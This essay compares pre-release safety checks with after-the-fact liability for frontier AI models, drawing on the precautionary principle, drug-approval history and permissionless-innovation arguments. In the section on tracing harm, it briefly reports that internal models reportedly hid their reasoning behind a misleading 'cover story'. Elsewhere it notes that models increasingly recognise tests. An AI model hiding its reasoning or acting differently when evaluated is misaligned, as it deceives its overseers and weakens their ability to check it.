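# Innovation versus safety in deploying powerful AI: checking before release or answering for harm afterwards

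## What the dispute is about

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what the law should require of these companies before they release a new model. Some want the company to show first that the model is safe. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, the view that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay guarding against serious harm. Others want the company to be free to release the model, learn from its use and pay for any damage it does. They appeal to permissionless innovation, the view that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear.

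A model is in use, and can do harm, well before the public sees it, but both camps talk about "release" as if it were one moment.

### From training to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system in use. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an immense body of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower examples and rewards for good answers, testing it as they go. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. Next, they deploy the system, either within the company or to people outside it.

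A duty to check could apply as early as pre-training. Anthropic has voluntarily tried something like this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend).

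The phrase "before release" tends to obscure internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected companies to use their most advanced systems in-house first, especially for AI research, and perhaps never to sell some of them. That expectation has held up well so far. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Her account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute the basic worry, saying "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026),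 in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe external oversight at this stage as limited, and two researchers told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies have many times gone without internal safeguards.

A legal duty that starts at public sale therefore starts too late for some harms. Much may depend on what the law means by "deploy". Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release.

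Before giving outsiders access to a model, the company runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Outside bodies sometimes run their own. Five leading developers have agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before public release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The company may then choose a limited release to a small or selected group of users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A pre-deployment obligation is a legal duty that a company must meet before release, such as testing, publishing a safety plan or getting approval. It would usually apply at about this stage, so whoever drafts it has to decide whether a limited release counts as a release.

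A duty to monitor becomes important with general release, but its effect depends on how the company releases the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. A check before release therefore matters far more for an open-weight model, because the company can do so little afterwards.

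Liability, the duty to pay for harm, applies only once harm has happened, which can be before release. If a model still in internal use damages someone else's computers, for example, a court could assess that damage.

### What "testing on the public" can mean

Critics of quick release often say that AI companies test their products on the public. Barnes (2026) makes this charge in the title *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The charge covers at least four practices, which deserve different answers.

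Companies sometimes release models with faults they know about, such as a tendency to invent facts. Warning users about invented facts helps somewhat, because they can then check the answers. A warning to users helps much less when the known problem threatens other people. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

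Some undiscovered faults are unavoidable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from ordinary use, so a clean result may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Companies that practise iterative deployment release successive models in order to learn from each how to make the next one safer. They openly accept that some faults will be discovered only after release, and they regard that discovery as the purpose of the approach.

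Another issue is experimenting on users without telling them. The standard example is a study published in 2014, in which researchers from Facebook and Cornell University altered the emotional tone of users' newsfeeds to see whether moods spread. According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), the researchers held that users had consented by accepting a data use policy that mentioned "research", while critics wanted the clear explanation that academic ethics requires. An AI company would face the same objection if it secretly gave two groups of users different versions of a chatbot to see which group became more attached to it.

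Exposing people to risk from a product they never chose to use is the hardest practice to defend on grounds of consent. A patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using an AI model has accepted no terms of use. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models, so in that case there was no product on sale for anyone to refuse.

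Economists call this kind of harm or benefit an externality because it falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. The buyer and seller have little reason to consider it unless the law or their conscience makes them. If a model helps to find a new medicine, for example, patients who never paid for the model benefit, and a delay in its release may harm them. Neither the outsiders who might be harmed by a release nor those who might benefit from it take part in the company's decision about when to launch.

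### Acting before harm and acting after it

To protect people from unsafe buildings, a town can send an inspector to check the plans and the structure before anyone moves in. Or it can let the builder go ahead without an inspection, and let anyone who is injured sue if the building collapses.

Inspection adds cost and delay to every building, including the sound ones, and catches only the faults an inspector knows to look for. However, it can find those faults before anyone is killed. Lawsuits after a collapse spare sound buildings this cost and delay, and the court can examine the rubble, which is better evidence than a drawing. But the injured have to find out why the building fell, show that the builder is responsible, and hope that the builder can pay. The prospect of a lawsuit also makes builders more careful, though less so if they expect nobody to trace the fault or if the damages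 would exceed everything they own.

Most towns both inspect buildings before they are used and hold builders liable for harm afterwards. But comparing AI to buildings makes inspection look better than it is in one respect, because building codes rest on a long record of collapses, while inspectors of frontier models have only a few years of experience with a product that keeps changing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

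David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on the dilemma in practice, explains why people know so little at first. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people turn it into products, use it on a large scale and build economic and social life around it. This spread also makes the technology hard to change.

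Opponents of early rules rely on the first half of the dilemma, that regulators know too little early on. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns against heavy regulation based on assumptions about the technology that can become outdated. For example, CSIS notes that US bills often use training computation to decide which models they cover. Yet Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A rule that counts only initial training computation can therefore miss a dangerous model.

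Supporters of checks before release point to the difficulty of changing course later. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes a similar point about critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the consequences only after significant harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. This leaves less time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which withdrawal becomes painful.

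Both halves of this argument prove less than the people who use them would like. If nobody can foresee a model's effects, regulators will struggle to write a good rule, but the company can't promise that the model is harmless either. Bad laws can also be as hard to remove as bad technology. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

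Collingridge's remedies for the problem, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment before it sets in. For AI, this advice seems to favour making small releases before large ones, ensuring that companies can still withdraw their models, and having customers keep a working alternative.

### Four facts that decide the question

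Whether to check first or correct afterwards depends on how large the harm could be at worst, whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone can see it and trace it to its source, and who bears it.

The size of the harm matters because a company can refund a customer or settle with a few hundred, but it cannot pay out more than it has. According to CSIS, current US state bills on frontier models set the threshold for a "catastrophic" event at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's approach also covers disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights.

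Undoing a harm can mean repairing the damage or preventing more of it. If a model gives a customer a wrong answer about an airline's refund policy, the company can do both. No one can repair a death, but a company may still prevent another by withdrawing the model. It can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded copies.

Learning from use and suing for damages both require someone to notice the harm and connect it to a model. This is easy when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice in writing, but hard when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, or when the effect is slow and spread across many people, like the weakening of critical thinking for which Bengio and colleagues see early evidence. The models may add to the difficulty. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story"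 for it.

A customer's consent counts for less when other people would bear the harm. An informed buyer can weigh a risk to himself against the benefit, but he cannot accept a risk to his neighbour on the neighbour's behalf.

These facts can support opposite policies for the same model. A system that invents a legal citation may also help someone break into a power company. Releasing the model and correcting it later works fairly well for the false citation, since a reader can spot the error and the maker can improve the model, but it works badly for the break-in.

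### The range of positions

Most parties want both checks and liability, but they differ over the proportions and over who should do the checking. The White House is near the permissive end. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its September 2026 terms to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments that day (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Even this administration has wavered. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, spoke of releasing models with significant security implications only after they had been "proven safe", before the government settled for a voluntary scheme in June. Several states go further and require developers to publish safety plans. Amodei (2026), in *We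 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants federal legislation that includes testing, auditing and limits on the pace of development, though he rejects a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting regulation in addition to liability, "not either alone". At the strict end, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

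## The precautionary case for proof of safety before release

People who want proof of safety before release usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Its versions differ so much that two people can both accept the principle and disagree about whether a company may release a particular model.

### Two versions of the principle

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). They agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This form is weak because a government may still decide that a measure costs too much, and the wording does not specify who has to produce the evidence. In the same declaration, governments also undertook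 to develop laws on liability for pollution, so they evidently saw no conflict between acting early and making polluters pay afterwards.

In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 activists, scholars, scientists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where they agreed on a much stronger version. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. The network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) explains their complaint that existing methods such as cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult job of proving what had hurt them.

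According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the strong form, unlike the weak form, also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible. Under the weak form, a government could require tests of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, even if nobody has yet shown that it does. Under the strong form, a tendency to invent medical advice might be enough to hold up a release until the company had proved the model harmless.

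The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to dissatisfaction with past decisions in which people disregarded early warnings and serious damage followed. Asbestos is a standard example. These cases show that waiting for certainty can be a terrible policy, but not how often early warnings turn out to be right, because a list of ignored warnings that came true leaves out the false alarms.

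### The argument for frontier models

Applied to frontier AI, the argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker runs roughly as follows:

1. The worst harms that a frontier model could do are very large.
2. Nobody can undo some of these harms.
3. The maker gains from an early release, while other people bear much of the risk.
4. The maker knows more about the model than anyone else does.
5. Someone who wants to expose other people to a very large and permanent harm for his own gain, and who holds the evidence about it, should produce that evidence first.
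6. So the maker should show that the model is safe enough before releasing it.

AI developers have given the first premise some support. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures are little evidence of how probable the harm is, but they make it awkward for those companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy.

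Deaths and the publication of a model's weights are the obvious cases of harm that nobody can undo. *Certified Safe* adds the theft of those weights. A foreign state that steals them is in much the same position as if it had trained the model itself, and no later judgment in an American court will get them back.

The third premise is weaker than it seems. *Certified Safe* describes a market failure in which developers and users collect most of the rewards while large populations bear the risk. But outsiders can share in the gains too. The argument that they never consented to the risk still holds.

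A company knows more than outsiders about how it trained a model and what its own tests found. It knows much less about what happens when a hospital or a school starts using the model. The company's inside knowledge is a good reason to make it produce the safety evidence, but does little to justify letting it judge that evidence. *Certified Safe* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to hurry through tests to meet a launch date.

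The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise, which is a moral one. Few people would object to this premise if a neighbour wanted to store explosives in his garage. It is less obvious when his project might also cure diseases, because the premise leaves out what others lose if he has to wait. The conclusion also depends on what "safe enough" means, since a company can show that a hundred skilled testers failed to get its model to help with a weapon, but not that nobody will ever succeed.

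### Sunstein's objection

The best-known objection to the strong form comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form gives no direction at all, because "every step, including inaction, creates a risk to health, the environment, or both". Suppose a new model is very good at finding security holes in hospital software. Attackers may use it if the company releases it, but if the company holds it back, defenders may leave holes open that the model would have helped them close. Requiring proof that a choice is harmless would therefore rule out both releasing the model and forbidding its release.

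Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, they assume that nature is benign, and they picture a bad outcome without asking how likely it is. They also forget that regulation has side effects. Another habit on his list, judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind, probably has the opposite effect for AI, leading people to underrate a catastrophe that has never happened.

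The objection is weaker against a burden of proof than against a general instruction to avoid risk. A burden of proof determines which side loses when evidence is missing. Criminal courts use one even though acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent both do harm. Paralysis follows only if the regulator has to meet the same burden as the company. Defenders of the strong form therefore need a reason to treat the two differently. A fairly good one is that the company profits from the release and holds most of the evidence about it.

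However, this reason does not account for how much the public loses while it waits for proof of safety. The Wingspread participants wanted decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing, but offered no rule for choosing among them.

### Precaution against catastrophe

Sunstein still supported precaution in narrower forms, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposed one version for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm. The version for irreversible harm borrows the idea of an option from finance, where a buyer pays now to keep a choice open. Similarly, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept some loss now to keep the power to prevent it. For AI, this could mean keeping a new model's weights on the company's own computers for some months before publishing them. Outside researchers would lose some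 of the benefits of an open model during that time, but the company could still withdraw it. Sunstein also warned that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommended special precautions against the worst case when harm could be catastrophic, and gave three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but can't put a probability on it.

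Under risk, a regulator knows the probabilities and can calculate expected harm, so a 1 percent chance of a million deaths counts as 10,000 deaths. This calculation is impossible under uncertainty, when the probabilities are unknown. One rule that works without them is maximin, under which the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. A person who knows nothing about the odds would be wise to take B.

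Gardiner, building on John Rawls, thinks maximin is reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for the extra gains the riskier option might bring, and could hardly accept that option's worst outcome. The threat must also be realistic. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. That seems right for extinction or a permanent loss of human control, but wrong for fraud and ordinary computer break-ins, where investigators have plenty of cases to count. Sunstein himself considers pure uncertainty rare, since regulators can often at least put a probability between two bounds.

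People could hardly accept mass death. The companies failed to rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons, which makes the threat realistic enough to pass a test meant to exclude fantasies, though it doesn't prove the models are dangerous.

The precautionary case for AI has difficulty meeting Gardiner's condition about gains. Sunstein writes that removing the worst cases would also deprive society of "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". But society would lose nearly all of those gains under a ban and only two months of them under a two-month check. A short check can therefore come close to meeting the condition, even though a ban fails it badly. However, a check becomes a ban if no company can pass it.

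Sunstein accepts that precautions have drawbacks, so he replaces the all-or-nothing test with two questions. He asks how much worse the worst case is and what society loses by avoiding it. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would ban a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. That ban might well be foolish, but it would look much more sensible if the worst case were human extinction. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and he lists AI among the possible cases.

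This conclusion calls for care because a society that faces many uncertain catastrophes could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for harms that are nearly sure to happen. Sunstein also observes that earlier writers' favourite examples of when to use maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. Those writers were confident that the conditions for using it held. People who make the same claim about AI may have better evidence, but they should expect to have to show it.

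### How approval works, and its two errors

Approval regulation is the strictest way to turn this thinking into law. The maker produces evidence that the product is safe, a public authority judges that evidence, and the maker cannot sell the product until the authority approves it. *Certified Safe* takes its two models from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs.

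A drug company first studies the dose and toxicity of a promising compound. It then runs several phases of trials on people, eventually thousands of them, and submits all the results to the FDA. The agency's experts take six to ten months to decide, and may investigate the company's claims in the meantime. For a new aircraft, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on tests to show that the design meets each safety requirement, and the manufacturer then tests prototypes on the ground and in the air. Supervision continues after approval. In 2024 the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX until inspectors could examine the aircraft.

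An authority of this kind can make two errors. It can let through a harmful product, or it can hold back a good one. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the product is harmful. Let *H* be the loss if the authority releases a harmful product, and *B* the benefit lost if it holds back a good one. Releasing the product then costs *pH* on average, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is the better choice when

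*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm and the benefit are equally large, the authority should approve any product that is more likely to be good than harmful. If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, it should approve only when the chance of harm is below 1 percent. The strong precautionary principle amounts to treating the harm as infinite, so no product with any chance of harm could pass. For frontier models, people disagree about the size of the harm, the size of the benefit and the chance of harm, which explains much of the heated debate.

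A stricter standard of proof lets fewer harmful products through but also blocks more good ones. Only better evidence can reduce both errors, and gathering it delays good products too. Officials may also lean towards caution because victims' families know whom to blame when an approved drug kills people, while patients who die because a drug came late seldom find out that it could have arrived sooner.

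### The record in medicines

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company sent out 633 crates, and that more than 100 people had died by the time government inspectors retrieved what was left. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to object.

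This may be the strongest case for checking first. A laboratory found the poison soon after doctors reported deaths, so a test before the sale could have found it too, and the test would have cost very little compared with the harm.

The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. In the United States, where FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it, there were 17 abnormal births. The disaster still led Congress to pass the 1962 drug amendments, which gave the FDA 180 days instead of 60 to review a new drug and required clinical trials to show that the drug was effective as well as safe.

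Kelsey stopped thalidomide with powers the FDA already had, so the episode is good evidence for the 1938 safety check. It is much weaker evidence for the requirement to prove effectiveness, which was added in 1962.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, examined what the new requirement had cost by comparing the years before and after the amendments. He counted new chemical entities (drugs built on a compound nobody had sold before) separately from other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing compounds.

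| New drugs per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

New chemical entities averaged 42 a year before the 1962 law and 16 a year after it. The number of other new drugs was already falling before the law, so the law can't explain that whole decline, but the number of new chemical entities had been rising slightly.

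Having fewer drugs would help patients if the missing ones were useless. To find out whether they were, Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay for a product and what they actually pay, and also used experts' evaluations of the drugs. He found that patients had lost far more from the absence of effective drugs than they had saved by not buying ineffective ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. An admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), put the loss at $300 million to $400 million a year and credited Peltzman with finding that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs any less common.

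The study started a long argument among economists. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it under Peltzman's own title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. In any before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed at the same time, such as the supply of promising compounds. Other economists tried to account for this by using the British drug industry as a control. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon concluded that the regulatory changes were a major factor, though not necessarily the only one, in the higher costs and risks of developing drugs. They also found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

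Peltzman's result is a serious warning to anyone who wants to copy drug approval, but its scope is limited. He weighed lost benefits against money wasted on drugs that didn't work, whereas the proposals for AI are about safety. Companies already had to submit evidence of safety before 1962, so his "before" period already included pre-market checks. And eight years is too short to measure the value of protection against a disaster that might happen once in several decades.

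*Peltzman Revisited* also examines two more recent changes. When American regulators made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The study estimates that this gain outweighed a loss of innovation. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the wider economy. In both cases the regulator kept its power to refuse approval but made decisions faster. That seems a more useful model for AI than either the FDA of the 1960s or no FDA.

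### What carries over to AI

The idea of licensing AI had prominent supporters in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company favoured "pre-deployment risk assessments" as part of a licensing system, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that depended on testing. *Certified Safe* worked out what such a system might look like, drawing mostly on the FAA:

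1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies to a regulator.
2. Before training starts, the company describes the model, estimates what it will be able to do and shows that its security is adequate. The regulator then decides whether to authorise the training.
3. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
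4. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the regulator permits release under stated conditions, which include monitoring afterwards.

Some features of the industry suit this scheme. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the regulator would have few applications to read. Development also goes through recognisable phases, which give the regulator natural points to intervene. *Certified Safe* adds that approval benefits buyers by giving them knowledge about a product that they could not easily get themselves. It draws this point from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues, who have studied approval regulation for many years.

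The first difficulty is writing the list of requirements. A drug trial has an endpoint, an outcome that researchers choose in advance, such as survival after five years, but there is no such endpoint for the safety of a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* cites *An FDA for AI?*, a paper by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, for the point that the risks of AI are so new that nobody can be confident of having listed them all. Even with a complete list, the company would still have to devise an experiment to show that its model meets each requirement.

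The statistics of drug trials don't transfer well either. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. For most drugs that is reassuring. But if 10,000 people a year tried to use a model to plan a mass killing, the same calculation, after 3,000 failed attempts in testing, would still allow for up to ten successes a year, and one might be too many. The calculation also assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people outside it, but attackers, unlike patients, are trying to cause harm and search for new ways around a model's safeguards.

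The FDA also approves a drug for particular uses, so it can weigh a cancer drug's side effects against the benefits to people with the cancer it treats. The same AI model may write a school essay, advise a patient and operate a company's computers, so there is no single benefit to weigh against the risk. A regulator could approve some uses and forbid others, but only where the company controls access. Once the weights are public, users can ignore those limits.

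The speed of change is another difficulty. A pill that passes its trials is chemically the same ten years later, but AI companies keep adjusting their models after release, so the regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product. If it required a full six-month review of each update, the public could be left using an older model whose faults the company had already fixed. The threshold for review would also become outdated quickly. *Certified Safe* notes that in late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then have to examine many more models, including those of small companies that can least afford the process.

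Aviation seems the better guide on some of these points, since the FAA and the manufacturer agree on the requirements for each design. But aircraft engineers, like building inspectors, have a long record of failures to work from, which evaluators of frontier models lack. *Certified Safe* itself recommends better evaluations as an urgent first step.

The largest difference from medicine is when the danger starts. An unapproved drug in a locked laboratory threatens hardly anyone, but a model can do harm while only its maker is using it, and a thief can take the weights as soon as training has produced them. *Certified Safe* would therefore have the regulator step in before training. Its schematic also allows a simpler start, which would require approval only before sale and add the earlier check once models become more attractive to thieves. Because internal systems are now well ahead of public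 ones, as Mills's sources describe, that simpler start would leave the most powerful models outside the approval system.

Even the full scheme depends on the regulator knowing what a company does with its own computers. *Certified Safe* counts unsanctioned use, including covert internal use, among the main challenges. An AI company could gain a great deal by secretly using an unapproved model for its research, whereas a drug company gains little by secretly using its own unapproved drugs. The proposal's remedies are better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for employees who report violations.

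## The permissionless-innovation case for release without approval

Opponents of approval argue that people have made most technologies safe by using them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If so, a law that forbids release until the maker has proved the technology safe would prevent much of the experience that makes later versions safe.

### Safety through trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this view its best-known defence in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He had sketched it after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in a letter to *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). He attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. He wrote that first models are rarely reliable, and that later ones improve as experience accumulates. Fewer trials mean fewer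 mistakes to learn from, so more faults stay uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another.

Wildavsky contrasted two strategies: anticipation, which means preventing harms, and resilience, which means recovering from unexpected harms and learning from them. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that resilience depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can use against problems they didn't foresee. On this view, economic growth is itself a safety measure. *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

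In his review of Wildavsky's 1988 book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) accepted that people must take some risks to gain long-term safety, but thought Wildavsky had overstated the point. Wildavsky had argued that societies keep getting safer while adopting new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that much of the improvement in health came from scientists discovering hazards and governments monitoring public health, which is closer to anticipation. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests lead them to learn in the way Wildavsky had in mind.

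Short's other complaint was about fairness. Under what Wildavsky called the "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks, which is easier to accept for people who don't bear those risks themselves.

### Reversing the burden of proof

The philosopher Max More turned similar ideas into a direct rival to the precautionary principle. His *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 meeting held by the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to improving human life through technology. He puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. That person must count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, prioritize known threats over hypothetical ones, and keep any restriction in proportion to the likely harm.

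Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argued that this burden of proof should be the default for technology policy. Innovators may experiment unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will do serious harm to society. He said government would still have a role. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe what his position would mean for AI. The government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning standards and guidance without legal force. People who suffer harm could still go to court.

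Max More calls the precautionary burden of proof illegitimate, but his own rule also needs a justification. Writers in this tradition offer four practical reasons for favouring the innovator.

### The benefits lost by waiting

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, wrote *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* in response to Kevin Hassett's remark about releasing models only once they were "proven safe". Their main example is the delay in approving medicines, but they think delaying an AI model could do even more harm because people would use it across the whole economy, including to read medical scans, flag rare diseases, match patients to clinical trials and find security holes. They also point out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

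As that last comparison shows, much depends on the length of the check. A six-month review would use up 40 to 60 percent of a model's useful life and a one-month review 7 to 10 percent, so an objection that is very strong against the longer review may be rather minor against the shorter one.

The comparison with medicine also overstates the loss from delay in one way. A patient waiting for the first effective drug against his disease has nothing to take, but a hospital waiting for a new AI model still has the old one. During the wait, the hospital loses only the difference between the two models. This difference may be small for summarising records and large for finding flaws in software, where a new model can do things its predecessor could not. Chilson and Thierer themselves think it reasonable for cybersecurity defenders to get powerful new tools early, which would recover some of the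 benefit during the wait.

Advocates of permissionless innovation also argue that officials overlook the unseen victims of delay. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete and immediate, and to go to identifiable private parties. A company with a finished model to sell knows what a delay costs it and will probably tell the regulator.

### What a regulator would have to know

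According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, anticipation requires a regulator to know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will prevent it without making things worse. They consider these demands "often impossibly" large. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would have to make such judgements about uses that nobody has thought of yet. Chilson, in remarks on the website of Encode, an AI safety group, warned that approval would create "a false sense of security", because laboratory testing can reveal only so much about a tool that people will use in many different places.

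An episode in June 2026 gave this argument fresh support. Chilson and Thierer (2026) recount in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers in order to comply. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that officials had heard about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and had to judge how serious it was with little time, little technical knowledge and a prejudice against the company. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, complained after Fable's return that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

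This is good evidence that officials can handle technical decisions badly when they improvise, but weaker evidence against a permanent body of specialists working under published rules. Neither Ball nor Londoño wants an FDA for AI, though both point out that the FDA has to follow procedures that were missing here.

How much a regulator needs to know also depends on what it is trying to find out. Finding out whether a new model gives a novice serious help with a known pathogen is hard, but it is a much narrower task than forecasting everything the model will do to schools, which nobody can do.

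### Compliance costs and capture

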